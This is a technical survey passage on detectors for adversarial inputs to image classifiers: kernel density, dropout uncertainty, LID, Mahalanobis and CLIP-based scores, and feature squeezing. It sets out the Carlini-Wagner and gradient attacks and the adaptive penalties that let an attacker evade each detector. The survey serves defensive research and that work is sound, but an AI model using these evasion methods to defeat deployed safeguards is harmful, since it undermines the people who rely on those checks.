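# Software detectors for adversarial inputs: kernel density estimation, feature squeezing, MagNet and network invariant checking

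## Adversarial inputs, detectors and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. The classifier is usually a neural network that sorts images, and the alteration is often too faint for a person to see. Biggio and colleagues in 2013 and Szegedy and colleagues in 2014 demonstrated this weakness in neural networks. Many proposals followed for networks that would label such inputs correctly, but most failed. By 2017 part of the field had turned to the more modest aim of recognising altered inputs and rejecting them. A procedure that does this is called a detector.

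Four detectors published between 2017 and 2019 cover much of the range of approaches. Kernel density estimation scores how unusual an input's features are. Feature squeezing compares the network's predictions before and after simplifying the image. MagNet uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input from a restricted representation, and measures the reconstruction error. Network invariant checking (NIC) tests whether the classifier's layers behave as they do on ordinary inputs.

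*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) gives practical reasons to detect adversarial inputs. A drone that detects one can fly back to its base, and the operator of an online classifier can identify the client who sent it. Detection also helps against an attacker who needs only one success, such as a malware author, because the operator may catch earlier failed attempts.

### The classifier

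A network receives an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel for grey images and three for colour. Three image sets recur in this literature. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 28 by 28 grey pixels (784 numbers). CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 numbers) in ten classes, such as trucks and airplanes. ImageNet contains large photographs in 1,000 classes, and Inception v3, a common network for it, takes 268,203 numbers per image.

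The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. The most common is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The numbers that come out are the layer's activations, and they feed the next layer. The last layer produces the logits, written Z(x): one raw score per class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities F(x) that add up to 1:

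F(x)ᵢ = exp(Zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ)

Logits of 5, 3 and 1, for example, become probabilities of about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the classifier outputs the first class. Softmax flattens large differences between logits. A class that leads its only rival by 10 in the logits already has a probability of 0.99995, so a lead of 20 gives almost the same probability. Both attackers and detectors make use of logit differences that barely change the probabilities.

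### How large a change is

An attack starts from an ordinary image x that the classifier labels correctly and looks for a nearby image x′ with a different label. If any wrong label will do, the attack is untargeted. If the attacker wants a particular wrong label t, it is targeted, which is harder. "Nearby" needs a measure, and the literature uses three:

- L0 counts the pixels that differ.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance: square every change, add up the squares, take the root.
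- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single pixel value.

The L0, L2 and L∞ measures can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Turning one MNIST pixel from black to white gives an L0 of 1, an L2 of 1.0 and an L∞ of 1.0. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L0 of 784, an L2 of 2.8 and an L∞ of 0.1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, remarked that no such measure matches human perception perfectly and took no position on which is best. Below, "distortion" means L2 distance with pixel values from 0 to 1, unless the text names another measure.

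*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a fairly simple partial explanation of why small changes to an input do so much damage. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values. If every pixel changes by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. This rise can be large even when ε is tiny, because n is huge. At Inception's input size, changes of 1/255 (one brightness step in an ordinary image file) raise the score by about 1,050 times the average size of a weight. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen in them.

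### The attacks in the detector papers

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from that argument. It computes the gradient of the network's training loss with respect to the image, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss. It then changes every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss, all in one step. Using ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%.

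*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps and clips the image back to within ε of the original after each step. Later papers often use projected gradient descent (PGD), which is essentially BIM from a random starting point.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) keeps L0 small. It ranks pixels by how much changing each one would raise the target class's score and lower the other classes' scores, then changes the top-ranked pixels until the label flips. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, reported 97% success on MNIST with changes to 4% of the pixels on average.

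DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), is untargeted and aims for the smallest L2 change. It treats the network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the network's label changes.

The Carlini-Wagner attack treats the search for an adversarial input as an optimisation problem and has a version for each of the three measures. In their 2016 paper, Carlini and Wagner compared it with older attacks on the same networks, using a thousand test images from each dataset. The table gives the average change each attack needed to reach the easiest wrong class.

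| Measure | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | Carlini-Wagner | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| L0 (pixels) | JSMA, better of two versions | 17 | 20 |
| L2 | Carlini-Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 |
| L2 | DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 |
| L∞ | Carlini-Wagner | 0.13 | 0.0092 |
| L∞ | BIM | 0.14 | 0.0078 |
| L∞ | FGSM | 0.22 | 0.015 |

The advantage is large for L0 and L2 but mostly vanishes for L∞, where BIM does slightly better on CIFAR-10. With randomly chosen target classes, FGSM succeeded on only 42% of MNIST images and 51% of CIFAR-10 images, while BIM and Carlini-Wagner reached 100%. Attacks on CIFAR-10 need a distortion of only 0.17, far less than on MNIST, so a detector has a much smaller change to pick up.

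### The Carlini-Wagner objective

The L2 version looks for the image x′ that solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c·ℓ(x′)

where

ℓ(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −k )

The term ‖x′ − x‖² is the squared distortion, and minimizing it keeps x′ close to the original image x. Minimizing the term ℓ moves x′ towards the target class t. ℓ is computed from the highest logit among all the other classes minus the logit of t. If those logits are 9 and 4, the difference is 5, and gradient descent can lower it by changing the image. At 0 the two classes are tied, and below 0 the classifier outputs t.

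The number k (κ in the papers) sets how far past the tie the search should go. With k = 0, the term stops falling as soon as the target class draws level, so the search then only minimises distortion and produces an image that just crosses the boundary. With k = 20, the term keeps falling until the target leads by 20. This produces a high-confidence adversarial example, which needs more distortion but lies deep inside the wrong class.

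The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. If c is too small, leaving the image unchanged minimizes the objective, so the label never changes. If c is too large, the label changes but the attack alters the image more than necessary. The attack searches for a suitable value for each image.

Using logits instead of probabilities matters because, near an ordinary image, the target's probability is almost zero and barely changes when the pixels do. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ there for one probability-based objective, against 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. No single c can balance the distortion against a term whose slope varies by a factor of half a million. The logits change at a roughly steady rate between the two images, so one value of c works throughout.

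### A detector is a score and a threshold

Each of the four detectors computes a score D(x) for an input x and rejects the input if the score exceeds a threshold τ. (Some detectors give suspicious inputs low scores, but flipping the sign makes them fit this definition.) The defender can set τ using only ordinary inputs, for example by computing D for 1,000 of them and choosing τ so that 50 scores lie above it. The detector will then wrongly flag about 5% of ordinary inputs, and this share is its false positive rate. Its detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that it flags.

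A detection rate means little without the false positive rate. Carlini and Wagner, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), retested two detectors trained on adversarial examples and found that on CIFAR-10 a 70% detection rate came with a 40% false positive rate. Even a 5% false positive rate can make most alarms false when adversarial inputs are rare. Suppose one input in a thousand is adversarial and a detector catches 95% of them at a 5% false positive rate. Out of 100,000 inputs, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real.

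Lowering the threshold catches more adversarial examples but also flags more ordinary inputs. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every threshold, and the ROC-AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random ordinary input, so 1.0 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. ROC-AUC is convenient for comparing papers, but it averages over all thresholds, including those with too many false positives for practical use. A detector with an ROC-AUC of 0.9 may still catch few adversarial examples at a false positive rate of 1%.

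The attack that produced the test examples matters as much as the metric. The same 2017 study rebuilt a detector that reads the classifier's inner layers. The detector identified 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples, but the best version detected only 81% of Carlini-Wagner examples, with a 28% false positive rate.

A software-based detector gets its score by extra computation on the input, the activations or the output, and needs no special hardware. Other detectors measure the hardware itself. *DetectX* (2021) is a design that reads electric currents inside an analogue chip. In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak (2026) put a resistor in the power line of a small microcontroller and tested whether its power use during a classification departed from the usual pattern. Over 318,400 test inputs, they missed 40 adversarial examples and raised no false alarms. Their attacks were FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner,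 which are old but still commonly used to test detectors.

### What the attacker knows

Each of these rates depends on what the attacker knew when making the examples, so none of them describes a detector by itself. Carlini and Wagner distinguished three cases in 2017, building on Biggio and colleagues, and other papers use different terms for much the same ones.

| Attacker | What the attacker knows | Other names |
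|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge | The classifier, but not that a detector exists | Oblivious, static |
| Limited-knowledge | The kind of detector and its training method, but not its parameters | Grey-box |
| Perfect-knowledge | The classifier, the detector and all their parameters | White-box |

Papers use the other names differently. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) uses separate scales for the attacker's knowledge of the classifier (white-box, grey-box or black-box) and of the detector (zero, limited or perfect). In that usage, a "white-box" attacker can be unaware that the detector exists, so a high detection rate against "white-box attacks" may be a zero-knowledge result. Paul and Zuzak use "white-box" for detectors that need access to the classifier's internals, so the term describes the defender's access. "Adaptive" describes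 any attacker who knows of the defence and designs the attack against it. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), a study of combined defences, distinguishes static from adaptive adversaries on this basis.

Across the three cases, the defender's task gets harder as the attacker knows more. A detector that fails against a zero-knowledge attacker also fails against better-informed ones, since they can run the same attack. If a detector stops an attacker with perfect knowledge, it will also stop one with limited knowledge. The limited-knowledge case is therefore informative only for a detector that stops the zero-knowledge attacker but not the perfect-knowledge one.

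That middle case is possible because of transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Transfer often occurs even between models with different designs and training data.

An attacker who cannot see the detector's parameters can therefore train a substitute in the same way on other data, attack the substitute, and submit the resulting examples to the real system. Carlini and Wagner tried this on the inner-layer detector described above, training two copies on separate halves of the data. Low-confidence examples made against one copy also got past the other 84% of the time. Raising the confidence increased this to 98% but also increased distortion by 28%.

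A defence masks gradients when it makes them useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Defensive distillation, a training method that left the softmax output almost unchanged by small changes to the input, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then found adversarial examples for every image they tried.

### Attacks that include the detector

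An attacker who knows about the detector has two conditions to meet at once: the classifier must give the wrong label, and the detector must accept the input. The general way to do this is to add a second penalty to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c·( ℓ(x′) + ℓ_D(x′) ), with ℓ_D(x′) = max( D(x′) − τ, 0 )

The new term is positive while the score is above the threshold and zero once the detector accepts the image, so the search does not add distortion just to lower the score further. Attacks of this kind are called adaptive attacks. The penalty must be different for each detector because each computes D differently.

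An attack on a classifier with a detector is judged by how often it succeeds and how much distortion it needs compared with an attack on the bare classifier. The extra distortion shows what the detector adds. Carlini and Wagner attacked the inner-layer detector on CIFAR-10 with a variant that treats "adversarial" as an eleventh class and seeks an image that is assigned to a wrong ordinary class. Mean distortion rose 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, and the images still looked identical to the originals. An MNIST detector that had reached 98.5% against a zero-knowledge attacker raised the distortion by only 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26, and the attack always succeeded.

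The penalty works only if gradient descent can minimise it, and a poor choice can make a weak detector look strong. One detector in the same study ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged inputs whose predictions varied. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from the first adaptive attack. The variation score used softmax probabilities, so gradient descent ran into the same vanishing gradients as before. Carlini and Wagner then rewrote the objective in terms of the logits of several randomised copies of the network, and the new attack evaded this detector too.

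## How kernel density estimation flags unusual features

*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) proposed kernel density estimation as a detector, based on a common picture of image data. An MNIST image is a point in a 784-dimensional space. Almost every point in that space looks like static, and the real digits occupy a thin, curved region called the data manifold, where each class has its own part. Moving along the manifold from the 4s to the 9s also changes the digit a human sees. An adversarial example changes the classifier's label but not the human's, so Feinman and colleagues reasoned that the attack must have pushed the image off the manifold, to a place with few training images nearby.

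They presented this as an assumption. Gal and Smith (2018) later found some support for it using synthetic images derived from MNIST, whose true density they knew. The adversarial images in that experiment lay off the manifold. Nobody knows the true density of real photographs, so researchers cannot run the same check on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

An image can be off the manifold and still be close to the region of the wrong class. Feinman and colleagues expected a density score to catch images far from that region but struggle with those just beside it. They added a second signal, based on dropout, for the harder cases.

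### The density score

The detector works on the last hidden layer, which is the layer just before the logits. Feinman and colleagues chose it because a network's deeper layers tend to arrange each class in a simpler shape than the raw pixels do. Write φ(x) for the activations of that layer on input x. The steps are:

1. Run the classifier on x and note the predicted class t.
2. Take the features φ(s) of every training image s that belongs to class t. The defender computes these once and stores them.
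3. Average the closeness of φ(x) to all of them:

K(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ² ), summed over all s in Xₜ

4. Flag x if K(x) is below a threshold.

Here Xₜ is the set of training images of class t, |Xₜ| is the number of images in it, and σ is a constant called the bandwidth. Each training image contributes a number between 0 and 1: 1 if its features coincide with those of x, 0.37 if they are a distance σ away, and 0.02 if they are 2σ away. The comparison uses the predicted class because the true class is unknown. If an attack causes a truck to be classified as an airplane, the detector measures how close the image's features are to those of real airplanes. K(x) can be converted to a score that rises with suspicion, as is conventional, by taking D(x) = −log K(x).

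Suppose the last hidden layer had a single number, and three training images of the predicted class had the values 1.0, 1.2 and 0.9. An input with the value 1.6 is at distances 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7 from them. With σ = 0.5, the three kernel terms, exp(−d²/σ²), are 0.24, 0.53 and 0.14, and their mean is 0.30. An input at 1.1, in the middle of the group, has a mean of 0.92, and an input at 2.5 has a mean of 0.0004. A threshold of 0.1 would accept the inputs at 1.1 and 1.6 and reject the one at 2.5.

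The result depends heavily on σ, as the same three inputs show with a smaller and a larger value:

| Feature of the input | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.999 |
| 1.6 | 0.00000004 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| 2.5 | practically 0 | 0.0004 | 0.92 |

With a small σ, the density is a set of narrow spikes around the training points, and even the input at 1.1 scores low. With a large σ, every input looks typical. The usual method is to pick the σ that makes the training data most likely under the density estimate, and more training data allows a smaller σ. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, instead searched for the σ that gave the best detection. They found 3.79 for MNIST, 0.26 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. A defender therefore has to tune σ for each network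 and dataset.

### Disagreement between dropout runs

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step so that the network does not rely too much on any one of them. Normally all units are on when the finished network classifies an image. Feinman and colleagues left dropout running, classified each input 50 times and measured how much the predicted probabilities varied:

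U(x) = (1/T) · Σ ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖(1/T) · Σ Fᵣ(x)‖²

T is the number of runs and Fᵣ(x) is the vector of probabilities in run r. U is the variance of each class's probability across the runs, summed over the classes. If every run produces the same probabilities, U is 0. If one run gives (0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.1, 0.9), the mean squared length is 0.82, the squared length of the mean is 0.5, and U is 0.32. Earlier theoretical work by Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani had linked dropout to Bayesian models, so the authors interpret a large U as a sign that the network is uncertain about the input.

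Density and dropout uncertainty miss different examples. Feinman and colleagues ran two versions of BIM, one that stops as soon as the label flips (BIM-A) and one that continues well past that point (BIM-B). On CIFAR-10, 98.8% of the BIM-B examples had a lower density than the original image, but only 4% had a higher uncertainty, because the attack had pushed them so far into the wrong class that every random copy of the network agreed on the wrong label.

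A logistic regression takes a weighted sum of the uncertainty U and the density score and turns it into a probability that the input is adversarial. It learns the weights from labelled examples, which were made by attacking every correctly classified training image. The combined detector was thus trained on the same kinds of attack used to test it, whereas a threshold on density or uncertainty alone needs only ordinary images.

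The test also counted randomly perturbed images as ordinary inputs. Their noise was about as large as the adversarial change, so a detector could not do well just by flagging every altered image. The combined detector's ROC-AUC was:

| Dataset | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.906 | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.981 | 0.979 | 0.926 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.722 | 0.811 | 0.954 | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.855 |
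| SVHN | 0.890 | 0.821 | 0.999 | 0.913 | 0.928 | 0.902 |

These figures were good for early 2017, but they are for a zero-knowledge attacker, and a detector with an ROC-AUC of 0.855 can still raise many false alarms. Density alone was weaker. When Ma and colleagues re-ran it as a baseline, its ROC-AUC was 0.65 against FGSM on CIFAR-10 and 0.69 against JSMA on MNIST.

### What happened under stronger attacks

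A few months later, Carlini and Wagner tested the density and dropout detectors separately, using the L2 version of their attack and all three kinds of attacker.

The density score failed on CIFAR-10 even against a zero-knowledge attacker. Carlini and Wagner compared each test image with its closest adversarial example, and in 80% of cases the adversarial example had the higher density. In those cases, a detector that rejects low densities would reject the original before the altered copy. Feinman and colleagues had found that 92% of their Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 had a lower density than the originals. However, they used the L0 version of the attack, which changes few pixels by a lot, and their examples had a mean distortion of 2.70. The closest L2 examples for Carlini and Wagner's network had a distortion of about 0.17. The networks also differed, with 82.6% accuracy for Feinman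 and colleagues' and 91.5% for Carlini and Wagner's. The density score probably reflected how far the attack had moved the image much more than whether the image was adversarial.

On MNIST the score did detect the zero-knowledge attack, so Carlini and Wagner went on to an attacker with perfect knowledge. They added this penalty to their objective:

ℓ_D(x′) = max( −log K(x′) − ε, 0 )

The constant ε was the median of −log K over the training images, so the penalty vanished only when the adversarial image looked at least as typical as half of the training set. The search started from an ordinary adversarial example, which the detector would usually catch, and adjusted it until the penalty was gone. The attack succeeded with a mean distortion of 3.81, compared with 2.05 for the undefended network. At 3.81, people begin to notice that something is wrong with the digit. A detector with a 5% false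 positive rate accepts images far less typical than the median, so an attacker facing one could probably succeed with less distortion.

In the limited-knowledge case, the defender built the density estimate from 95% of the training data and the attacker had only the other 5%. The attack succeeded with the same distortion as the perfect-knowledge attack. This is not surprising, because even the perfect-knowledge attack had estimated the density from only 100 random training images to save time. Keeping the stored features secret provides almost no protection if the attacker can collect similar images.

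Dropout uncertainty was more effective. It detected 75% of a zero-knowledge attacker's adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. The logit-based adaptive attack described earlier, which requires many random copies of the network to agree on the wrong label, succeeded 98% of the time. The distortion rose to 3.68 on MNIST and to 1.1 on CIFAR-10, about five times the CIFAR-10 baseline, although the changes there were still invisible. On MNIST, examples made against one network also fooled another, trained on different data, 90% of the time. Raising the distortion by 15%, to 4.23, increased this to 98%.

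Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors in their study that they had not completely broken. They explained that evading it takes more distortion because each random copy of the network acts a little like a separate model. An example that fools nearly all the copies has to transfer between them, and on CIFAR-10 transferable examples need about four times the distortion of ordinary ones.

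### Why an attacker can steer the density

The density score depends only on the image's predicted class and its features φ(x). Two images with the same features get the same score, however different they look. The attacker therefore only needs an image whose features are typical of the wrong class, even if the image itself is not, and those features come from the same network that the attacker is already fooling.

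The logits are a linear function of φ(x), so an attack that raises the logit of class t has to move the features in the direction the network associates with t, which is generally where the training images of class t lie. Feinman and colleagues saw this when they followed a few MNIST images through the steps of BIM and plotted the density under both classes. The density under the original class fell while the density under the wrong class rose, and the two lines usually crossed near the step where the label changed. They expected the image to approach the wrong class's region without entering it, but nothing in the network keeps it out. The score is differentiable, so an attacker can follow its gradient into the region.

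The extra distortion needed to evade the density detector on MNIST is probably due to the dataset. Carlini and Wagner pointed out that the detector is in effect a nearest-neighbour classifier running on a network's features, and that earlier work had found a similar classifier hard to fool on MNIST. The advantage did not carry over to CIFAR-10, and they advised against judging any defence on MNIST alone.

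### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues argued that density was the wrong thing to measure near an adversarial example. In their two-dimensional illustration, an ordinary point and an adversarial one both had 50 neighbours within the same radius, the same mean distance to their nearest neighbours (0.19) and the same kernel density (0.92), but the neighbours were arranged differently around each point.

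Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) captures that arrangement. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle makes it contain four times as many points, or 2². In a solid volume, doubling the radius of a ball gives eight times as many, or 2³. The exponent is the dimension, and LID estimates it around a single point x from the distances r₁ to rₖ to its k nearest neighbours:

LID(x) = −( (1/k) · Σ log( rᵢ / rₖ ) )⁻¹

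If three neighbours are at distances 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, the estimated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is about 3.3. If they are at 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0, it is about 19, because the neighbours are all at nearly the same distance, which is typical of high-dimensional spaces. In the drawn example, the ordinary point had an LID of 1.53 and the adversarial point 4.36. The argument for expecting higher LID at adversarial points in general is that ordinary images lie on a surface of fairly low dimension, while an attack can change every pixel and so move an image off that surface in a direction in which the data does not vary.

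The detector estimates local intrinsic dimensionality at every layer of the network from an input's nearest neighbours among 100 randomly chosen ordinary images, then combines the estimates with logistic regression. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, it reached an ROC-AUC of 0.992 on MNIST, 0.989 on CIFAR-10 and 0.976 on SVHN. In the same test, a detector combining kernel density and dropout uncertainty reached 0.954, 0.938 and 0.907.

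Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, adding an LID penalty to the Carlini-Wagner objective, as had worked against density. It failed on 95.7% to 100% of the images, depending on the dataset. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that this failure was weak evidence that the detector was robust. The LID formula is differentiable, but according to the paper's preprint, gradient descent fails to minimise it, so the adaptive attack made little progress. They succeeded with a much simpler attack, making high-confidence adversarial examples against the classifier alone. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 5% with no pixel changed by more than 0.031.

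Ma and colleagues had offered LID mainly as a way to study adversarial examples and had left varying attack confidence to future work. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that detection got worse as the confidence of the examples rose. They also found that LID was ineffective against examples transferred from another network. A zero-knowledge attacker can therefore defeat LID just by raising the confidence, which is a worse result than kernel density estimation had on MNIST.

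### Distance scores since 2018

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) replaced the stored training features with a summary. For each layer, the defender computes the mean feature vector μ of every class and one covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the features spread in each direction. The score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

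M(x) = min over classes c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

The squared Mahalanobis distance is like an ordinary squared distance, except that a step counts for more in a direction where the features hardly vary. Using it amounts to estimating density by treating each class as one bell-shaped cloud. The distance depends on a covariance matrix, which becomes hard to estimate when there are many features and classes. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) describes a variant that did worse than the standard Mahalanobis detector against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attacks on CIFAR-100 (a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10), and attributes this to unstable covariance estimates.

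In 2025 and 2026 the scoring methods stayed much the same, but the features increasingly came from large pretrained encoders, usually CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes two such detectors, GAD-VLP and GeoDetect, which apply kernel density, LID, Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance to the features of vision-language models. The paper's own detector records how strongly an image matches a fixed set of general text prompts, and it beat the feature-distance methods in the paper's comparison. *KoALA* (2025) finds the nearest class centre using two different distance measures and flags the input if they give different classes.

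A detector built on a pretrained encoder needs no access to the classifier. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, began with a plain distance score in CLIP's feature space. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, its ROC-AUC was 0.94 against FGSM and 0.89 against PGD, but only 0.66 against Carlini-Wagner and 0.67 against DeepFool. The last two attacks search for the smallest change that fools the classifier, which leaves the least for a detector to pick up. Kernel density estimation showed the same weakness on CIFAR-10 in 2017. Even the CLIP results assume a zero-knowledge attacker, since the attacks targeted the classifier and not CLIP.

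Detectors trained on top of CLIP score far higher. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 99.8% accuracy for a fine-tuned detector on face images altered by eight attacks. All eight were gradient-based attacks from the FGSM family or close to it. When the detector was trained on FGSM alone, its accuracy on the attack least like FGSM fell to 94.5%.

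Adaptive tests of distance scores are rarer. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) applied a Mahalanobis detector to a CIFAR-10 network and caught 98% of ordinary PGD examples at a 5% false positive rate, while a detector based on softmax confidence caught none. The paper mainly studies images altered so heavily that people can no longer recognise them, though the network keeps its original, correct label. The Mahalanobis detector flagged all of these too. Borji then added the Mahalanobis distance to the attacker's objective with a small weight. Detection dropped from 100% to 0%, while at least 99% of the attacks still succeeded and the size of the change to the images stayed the same. A second detector, fitted to separate data that the attacker had not used, also caught nothing, which matches what Carlini and Wagner found with 5% of the MNIST training set. Borji ran this adaptive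 attack only on the heavily altered images, but the distance penalty acts on the features in the same way whichever label the attacker wants, so there is little reason to expect the detector to keep catching PGD examples that include it.

In the same experiments, one version of the detector, with a separate covariance matrix for each class, seemed to resist the attack. But Borji had set its threshold on the data used to fit it, and its real false positive rate was 77%. Kernel density estimation has a milder form of this problem, because the estimate counts each training image as its own neighbour, which makes the image look more typical than a new one would. The threshold should be set using images that were not used to fit the detector.

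Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, report a more favourable result against adaptive attacks in a neighbouring field. They detect defects in product photographs, given only four normal examples, by measuring the nearest-neighbour distance between features from the pretrained encoder DINOv2. A nearest-neighbour search gives an attacker poor gradients, so they trained a small network to predict the distance and attacked through that network. Under attack, their defence improved image-level ROC-AUC by about 27% over the undefended detector, and it held up when the attack took the defence into account. However, the attacker in this setting only has to fool the distance score and does not also have to change a classifier's label.

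## How feature squeezing compares predictions before and after simplifying the input

Unlike density and distance scores, which depend on where an input's features lie relative to those of other images, feature squeezing needs only the classifier's output. It classifies the image and a simplified copy, and rejects the image if the two predictions differ too much. Xu and colleagues posted the method in April 2017 and presented a revised version at a security conference in February 2018. The two versions set their thresholds very differently, which matters for the attacks described below.

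Images carry more detail than classification needs. A grey pixel in an ordinary image file has 256 possible values and a colour pixel about 16 million, yet people read a handwritten digit just as easily in pure black and white. An attacker can use the extra detail to make changes that people overlook but that affect the network's prediction. Feature squeezing simplifies images so that many slightly different ones become identical, which leaves the attacker fewer distinct inputs to search. To work as a detector, squeezing has to undo enough of an adversarial change to alter the prediction, while leaving predictions on ordinary images nearly unchanged.

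### The three squeezers

Bit-depth reduction allows each pixel fewer possible values. For b bits, a pixel value x becomes

round( x·(2ᵇ − 1) ) / (2ᵇ − 1)

With b = 3, the permitted values are 0, 1/7, 2/7, ..., 1. A pixel at 0.40 becomes 3/7, or 0.429. If an attacker raises it to 0.43, it still becomes 0.429, so rounding removes the change. With b = 1, every pixel becomes black or white depending on whether it is below or above 0.5. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so rounding usually removes even a change of 0.3 per pixel. Bit-depth reduction therefore works best against L2 and L∞ attacks, which make small changes to many pixels. It does little against L0 attacks, because a pixel that has gone from black to white stays white after rounding.

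Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median value in a small window around it. If a 3 by 3 window holds six values of 0.1, two of 0.2 and a 1.0 in the centre, the centre pixel becomes 0.1. This removes the isolated extreme pixels that L0 attacks produce and keeps object edges fairly sharp.

Non-local means also averages pixels, but over a wider area. For each small patch, it finds similar patches in a larger search window and replaces the patch with a weighted average of them. Averaging partly cancels the noise but keeps the structure the patches share.

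Xu and colleagues measured how often a CIFAR-10 network gave the correct label after each squeezer simplified the input. The Carlini-Wagner attacks in this table target the class that follows the true one in the list.

| Squeezer | Carlini-Wagner L2 | Carlini-Wagner L0 | FGSM | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 15% | 94.8% |
| Bit depth, 4 bits | 84% | 7% | 21% | 93.1% |
| Median, 2 by 2 | 87% | 88% | 38% | 89.3% |
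| Non-local means | 84% | 11% | 27% | 91.2% |

The median filter recovers the most labels but lowers accuracy on ordinary images by more than five points. A detector avoids this loss because it uses the squeezed prediction only for comparison. Xu and colleagues also warned against using a squeezer alone as a defence. An attacker facing the 1-bit filter could submit an image with every pixel at 0.49 or 0.51, which looks uniformly grey to a person but which the filter turns into any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses.

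### The score

The score is the largest L1 distance between the softmax output on the original image and the output on any of its squeezed copies:

D(x) = max over squeezers s of ‖F(x) − F(s(x))‖₁

The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two outputs' class probabilities. It ranges from 0, when the outputs are identical, to 2, when each puts all its probability on a different class, and it equals twice the amount of probability that has moved between classes. Xu and colleagues used the maximum distance across squeezers because a defender does not know which attack to expect, and the squeezer that best undoes a given attack should produce the largest distance. The drawback is that, on an ordinary image, the maximum comes from whichever squeezer does the most damage.

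Suppose there are three classes and the threshold is 0.3076, the MNIST value in an early version of the detector. One image gives (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) before squeezing and (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) after it. The differences are 0.70, 0.70 and 0, which sum to a score of 1.40. This is above the threshold, so the detector flags the image. Another image gives (0.04, 0.93, 0.03) before squeezing and (0.10, 0.86, 0.04) after it. Its score is 0.06 + 0.07 + 0.01 = 0.14, which is below the threshold, so it passes.

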